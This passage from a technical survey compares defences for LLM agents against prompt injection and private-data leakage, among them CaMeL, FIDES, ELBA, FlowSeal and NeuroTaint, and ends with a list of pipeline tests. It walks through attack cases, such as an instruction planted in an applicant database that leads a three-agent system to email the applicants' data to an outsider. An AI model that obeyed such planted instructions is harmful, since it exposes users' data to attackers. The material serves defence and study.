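A custom interpreter runs the program and records that `address` came from `email`. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, such as one that allows only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address fails the check, so the interpreter stops or asks the user.

The design also improves privacy. The privileged model processes only the request, so its provider receives none of the user's emails. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it can be small enough to run on the user's machine.

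CaMeL depends on people to write a policy for each tool, and *SPA* notes that the guarantees hold only if those policies are correct and complete. Users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. The quarantined model can also extract the wrong meeting time, and a policy about recipients would not catch the error. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, and noted that CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

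The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One agent read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator had the data summarised, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

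Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. On their benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with the two channels. The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 is tiny, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the flaw than the averages.

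### FIDES

CaMeL's planner must commit to a plan before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns the email, FIDES hides a field in a variable only if the field's label is more restrictive than the labels of what the planner has already read. The planner might therefore see a trusted timestamp, but only a variable name in place of the email's text.

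An isolated model then extracts the address into another variable. When the planner issues the command to send the reminder, code checks the labels. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. The attacker's address fails this check, and so does Bob's real address if it appears only in the email.

Now suppose the user adds "but only if the meeting is still on". The planner needs information from the email to decide what to do. It can query the isolated model for a yes or no and read only that answer. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but reject free text from it.

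According to Costa and colleagues, code in FIDES checks the policy before every tool call, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* says that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model. The accuracy of the extracted details does depend on a model. Because FIDES tracks only explicit flows, someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. These are the results from May 2025, with task completion averaged over the four environments:

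| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack in both planners, and FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, its lead over the ordinary planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for example, require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

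The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from. They also left restricted answer types out of the test, so the results don't show how well the yes-or-no mechanism works.

### Language-based agent control

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) rely largely on a compiler to limit what an agent can do. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it may have, such as writing to a file. The developer chooses the type, and before a program runs, the type checker rejects it if it doesn't match.

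In one test, agents compiled lists of references. ELBA's types allowed its agent to write only entries that came from DBLP, a bibliographic database. Over 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary agent got 19 of 1,002 references wrong, while the agent using ELBA got none of 925 wrong.

For the reminder, the main agent would start a sub-agent to read the email. The sub-agent loses privileges as soon as it reads untrusted text. It returns the address in a sealed, labelled form, which the main agent can pass on but can't open without taking on the same label. The function that sends email checks the label and refuses to send the message. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may use tools, as long as each tool accepts its reduced privileges. The label checks happen while the program runs, and the type checker ensures that no program can bypass them.

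Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the generated code passes the type checker. The proof doesn't show that the developer's types express the right policy, and the program still relies on a model to identify Bob's address in the email.

They compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using 2026 models. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when nobody attacked:

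| System | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| CaMeL, policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ELBA, no policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ELBA, policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The policies caused most of the loss, rather than splitting the agent. ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but took about three times as long because it calls a model again whenever it has to react to data. ELBA also used a new kind of policy, so the comparison reflects differences in the policies as well as the designs.

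All four models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks in every setting, even with the policies off, so these attacks no longer show which design is safer. To test the worst case, Zhou and colleagues forced any ELBA sub-agent that read an injected instruction to carry it out. Without policies, 16 to 42 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents completed only 40 to 48 percent of their tasks, compared with 67 to 76 percent without policies.

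### Private data in ordinary messages

An outsider can also obtain private data without injecting any instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes agents that leaked a person's health details when someone asked them to fill in their part of a shared document, or to delete the incorrect entries from a list. The agents had instructions in their prompts to check for consent before answering a request for information, but they didn't recognise these tasks as requests for information.

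The paper's defence, FlowSeal (September 2026), has a program intercept every message and shared edit before it leaves. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't trusted, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the records and answers "safe" or "blocked". The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 in these tests:

| | Detailed privacy prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Private items leaked, shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
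| Private items leaked, list clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Private items leaked, request and reply on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |
| Private items shared when the owner would consent | 66.6% | 32.7% |

FlowSeal cost $0.109 per run, compared with $0.092 for an agent with no defence, and increased the running time by 37 percent. The last row of the table shows that agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often, so they also withheld information they should have shared. This problem didn't appear in the harmless tasks.

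Code ensures the check runs, but a model still decides what to release. When the researchers replaced the checking model with one that always answered "safe", the leak rate for the shared document rose to 24.9 percent. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal's leak rate was zero, compared with 34.7 percent for an earlier defence, but the test counted only leaks that repeated facts word for word.

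### Influence that survives rewording

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run to determine which sources influenced its actions. It tracks sources even when the agent stores a text in memory and uses it days later. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of the source, such as exact markers, shared wording or similar meaning.

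Some influence leaves no such trace. For example, an agent might follow a web page's instruction to submit its results to another address first, without repeating any of the page's words. If NeuroTaint finds no trace, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had said something neutral. This gives only the model's estimate, whereas a swap test would run the agent again.

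Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in which GPT-4.1 mini acted as the agent. NeuroTaint detected 187 of 200 real flows and raised false alarms in 16 of the other 200 scenarios. The audit added 0.25 seconds per run, and each question about a neutral source used 457 tokens on average. FIDES, which is designed to block risky actions rather than establish whether a text influenced them, detected 108 flows with 106 false alarms.

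False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where real flows are rarer. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a real flow, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct alarms and 792 false ones. Ordinary runs might cause fewer false alarms than the benchmark, which includes deliberately confusing cases.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of flows that NeuroTaint detected fell to 54.7 percent. Cai and colleagues labelled each scenario by what was supposed to happen, but the stronger model apparently refused many of the harmful actions, so many of the flows counted as missed never occurred.

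### Narrow interfaces and bit budgets

A designer can avoid some of the work of finding unintended channels by restricting what the sending stage can output. A field with eight allowed values carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per call, whatever the sending model does. But 1,000 calls can carry 3,000 bits, enough for 375 eight-bit characters of a customer's record.

The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the sender can also fail to answer, there are nine possible outcomes, or about 3.17 bits. Different error messages or a choice of when to call would add more.

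To set a budget, the company can start from the guess it wants to prevent. Suppose a customer's record contains a four-digit PIN, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. Each bit at most doubles the chance of guessing the PIN in one try:

| Calls | Bits | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.64% |
| 3 | 9 | 5.12% |
| 4 | 12 | 40.96% |
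| 5 | 15 | 100% |

If the company accepts a chance of at most 1 percent, a program should allow two calls and refuse the third. It has to count calls per customer, because a count per conversation would restart with each new conversation. Computing the field once and storing it is better, because rereading the stored value reveals nothing more. The sending model also has to start a new conversation for each customer, so that a call about one customer can't carry information about another.

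An information budget cannot protect a one-bit secret, such as whether a customer has missed a payment, so any field that reaches the judge must not depend on that fact at all.

Narrow fields also protect integrity only to a limited extent. Costa and colleagues consider a yes or no unlikely to carry a prompt injection, while Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to make a planner take the branch an attacker wants. One bit can't contain a new instruction, but an attacker who controls the answer to "Is the meeting still on?" decides whether Bob gets his reminder. The designer therefore has to be willing to accept every action that an allowed value could trigger. Restricting the type doesn't protect the address, because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

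### Who may release what

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes how to classify the rules for declassification, the authorised release of restricted information, by what information is released, who may release it, where and when. In the running example, the company's privacy officer might allow the program that builds the judge's prompt to include the customer's contract type, once per question. *Agent libOS* ties each approval to one exact text and one recipient, so an agent can't change the text after it is approved.

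A user's approval should be just as specific. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions Prudentia, a system that distinguishes between approving an action and giving permission to trust data. If the user approves sending one reminder to a new address, the assistant shouldn't treat that address as trusted from then on.

The release rule must not depend on untrusted data. If the program releases a customer's record whenever a message says that the customer has agreed, anyone who can write such a message can obtain the record. The program should instead look up the customer's consent in the company's own database.

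Seip and colleagues apply the same principle to endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A component that never sees the proposed value uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be, and code compares the two. For the reminder, code could look up Bob in the user's contacts and accept the address from the email only if it matches. The attacker can make this check fail but can't get a different address through. Asking a second model whether the address looks right would be less safe, because the value can contain text written to persuade that model.

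This kind of check can let agents complete many tasks that strict separation blocks. In a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Seip and colleagues' system completed 86.2 percent of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 18.5 percent for a version of CaMeL. No attack on their system succeeded.

A summariser can easily leak private information. Suppose a model summarises the customer's record, with instructions to leave out private details, and the program marks the summary as public without checking it. The program then releases whatever the model wrote, even if the model overlooked a hint about missed payments or followed an instruction in the customer's message to mention them.

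A summary should keep the labels of everything the summariser read. If a later stage needs a value from the summary, the model can propose one, and trusted code can check it against a list before releasing it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach, but never to release free-text explanations.

### The running example, redesigned

Drafts written without the customer's record can go to the judge, but they don't account for missed payments. The company can solve this by having every model write two versions of each answer, one for a customer who has missed payments and one for a customer who hasn't. A program checks the record only after the judge has ranked both sets, then picks the set that fits the customer.

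| Step | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A program prepares the prompt | Question, refund policy, contract type | The same material, in a new conversation |
| Models A to D write | That prompt | Two drafts each, with placeholders for names, amounts and dates |
| The rewriter edits | The eight drafts, in a new conversation | Eight drafts in the house style |
| A program removes metadata | The edited drafts | Two shuffled sets of four, with random labels |
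| The judge ranks | Question, policy, contract type and both sets | One order for each set |
| A program finishes the answer | Both orders and the customer's record | The top answer from the right set, with the details filled in |

The judge receives the same kind of input whether or not the customer has missed a payment. It gets only the contract type from the record, which is at most 2 bits. The design needs twice as many drafts, and each further yes-or-no fact would double the number again, so it suits only a few important facts. Nobody has ranked the finished answer, so staff should check a sample of them on the company's own servers.

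The program accepts only a valid order for each set. Staff may read the judge's written reasons, but no program or later model acts on them. Because a customer can still influence the order, the company should limit how much any one customer can affect which models it keeps.

For secret 1, the company should use an unrelated judge and still test whether it favours any of the writing models.

### Tests before use and after each model change

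The company will have to write its own tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for agents and found none that covers the complete chain from sources to final result. The redesigned pipeline should pass these:

1. **Change the record.** Change the number of missed payments from none to two, and compare the prompts that the program prepares for the writing models. Then do the same for the judge's prompt, using the same saved drafts and the same random labels and order. In both comparisons the prompts must be identical to the last character.

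2. **Search for planted data.** Put invented names and amounts in test records and look for them in every outgoing request and log. Look for paraphrases too.

3. **Assume that the models obey the attacker.** Replace each model that reads the customer's question with a script that returns the most harmful output its interface allows. The program must still block every forbidden action and release.

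4. **Send invalid outputs.** Try an order with a missing answer, an empty reply and a very long one. The program must reject them all in the same way, and every retry must count towards the budget.

5. **Use up the budget.** If the contract type or any other released field can change, request it for the same customer until the program refuses. Then start a new conversation and confirm that it still refuses.

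6. **Change the untrusted text.** Add a claim of consent to the customer's question. The program must release exactly the same information as before.

7. **Test for authorship.** Train a classifier on the edited drafts to see how recognisable the authors are. Then measure whether the judge favours any model's answers beyond their quality, with a limit set in advance.

8. **Measure what the separation costs.** Compare the quality of the finished answers with those of the old pipeline, including questions that can only be answered by mentioning missed payments. Record the cost and the delay as well.

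The company should run all eight tests again whenever it changes a model. A new model may well affect the results for authorship and answer quality, but it should not affect those for changed records, invalid outputs, budgets or claims of consent. If it does, a rule that the company meant to enforce in code still depends on a model.
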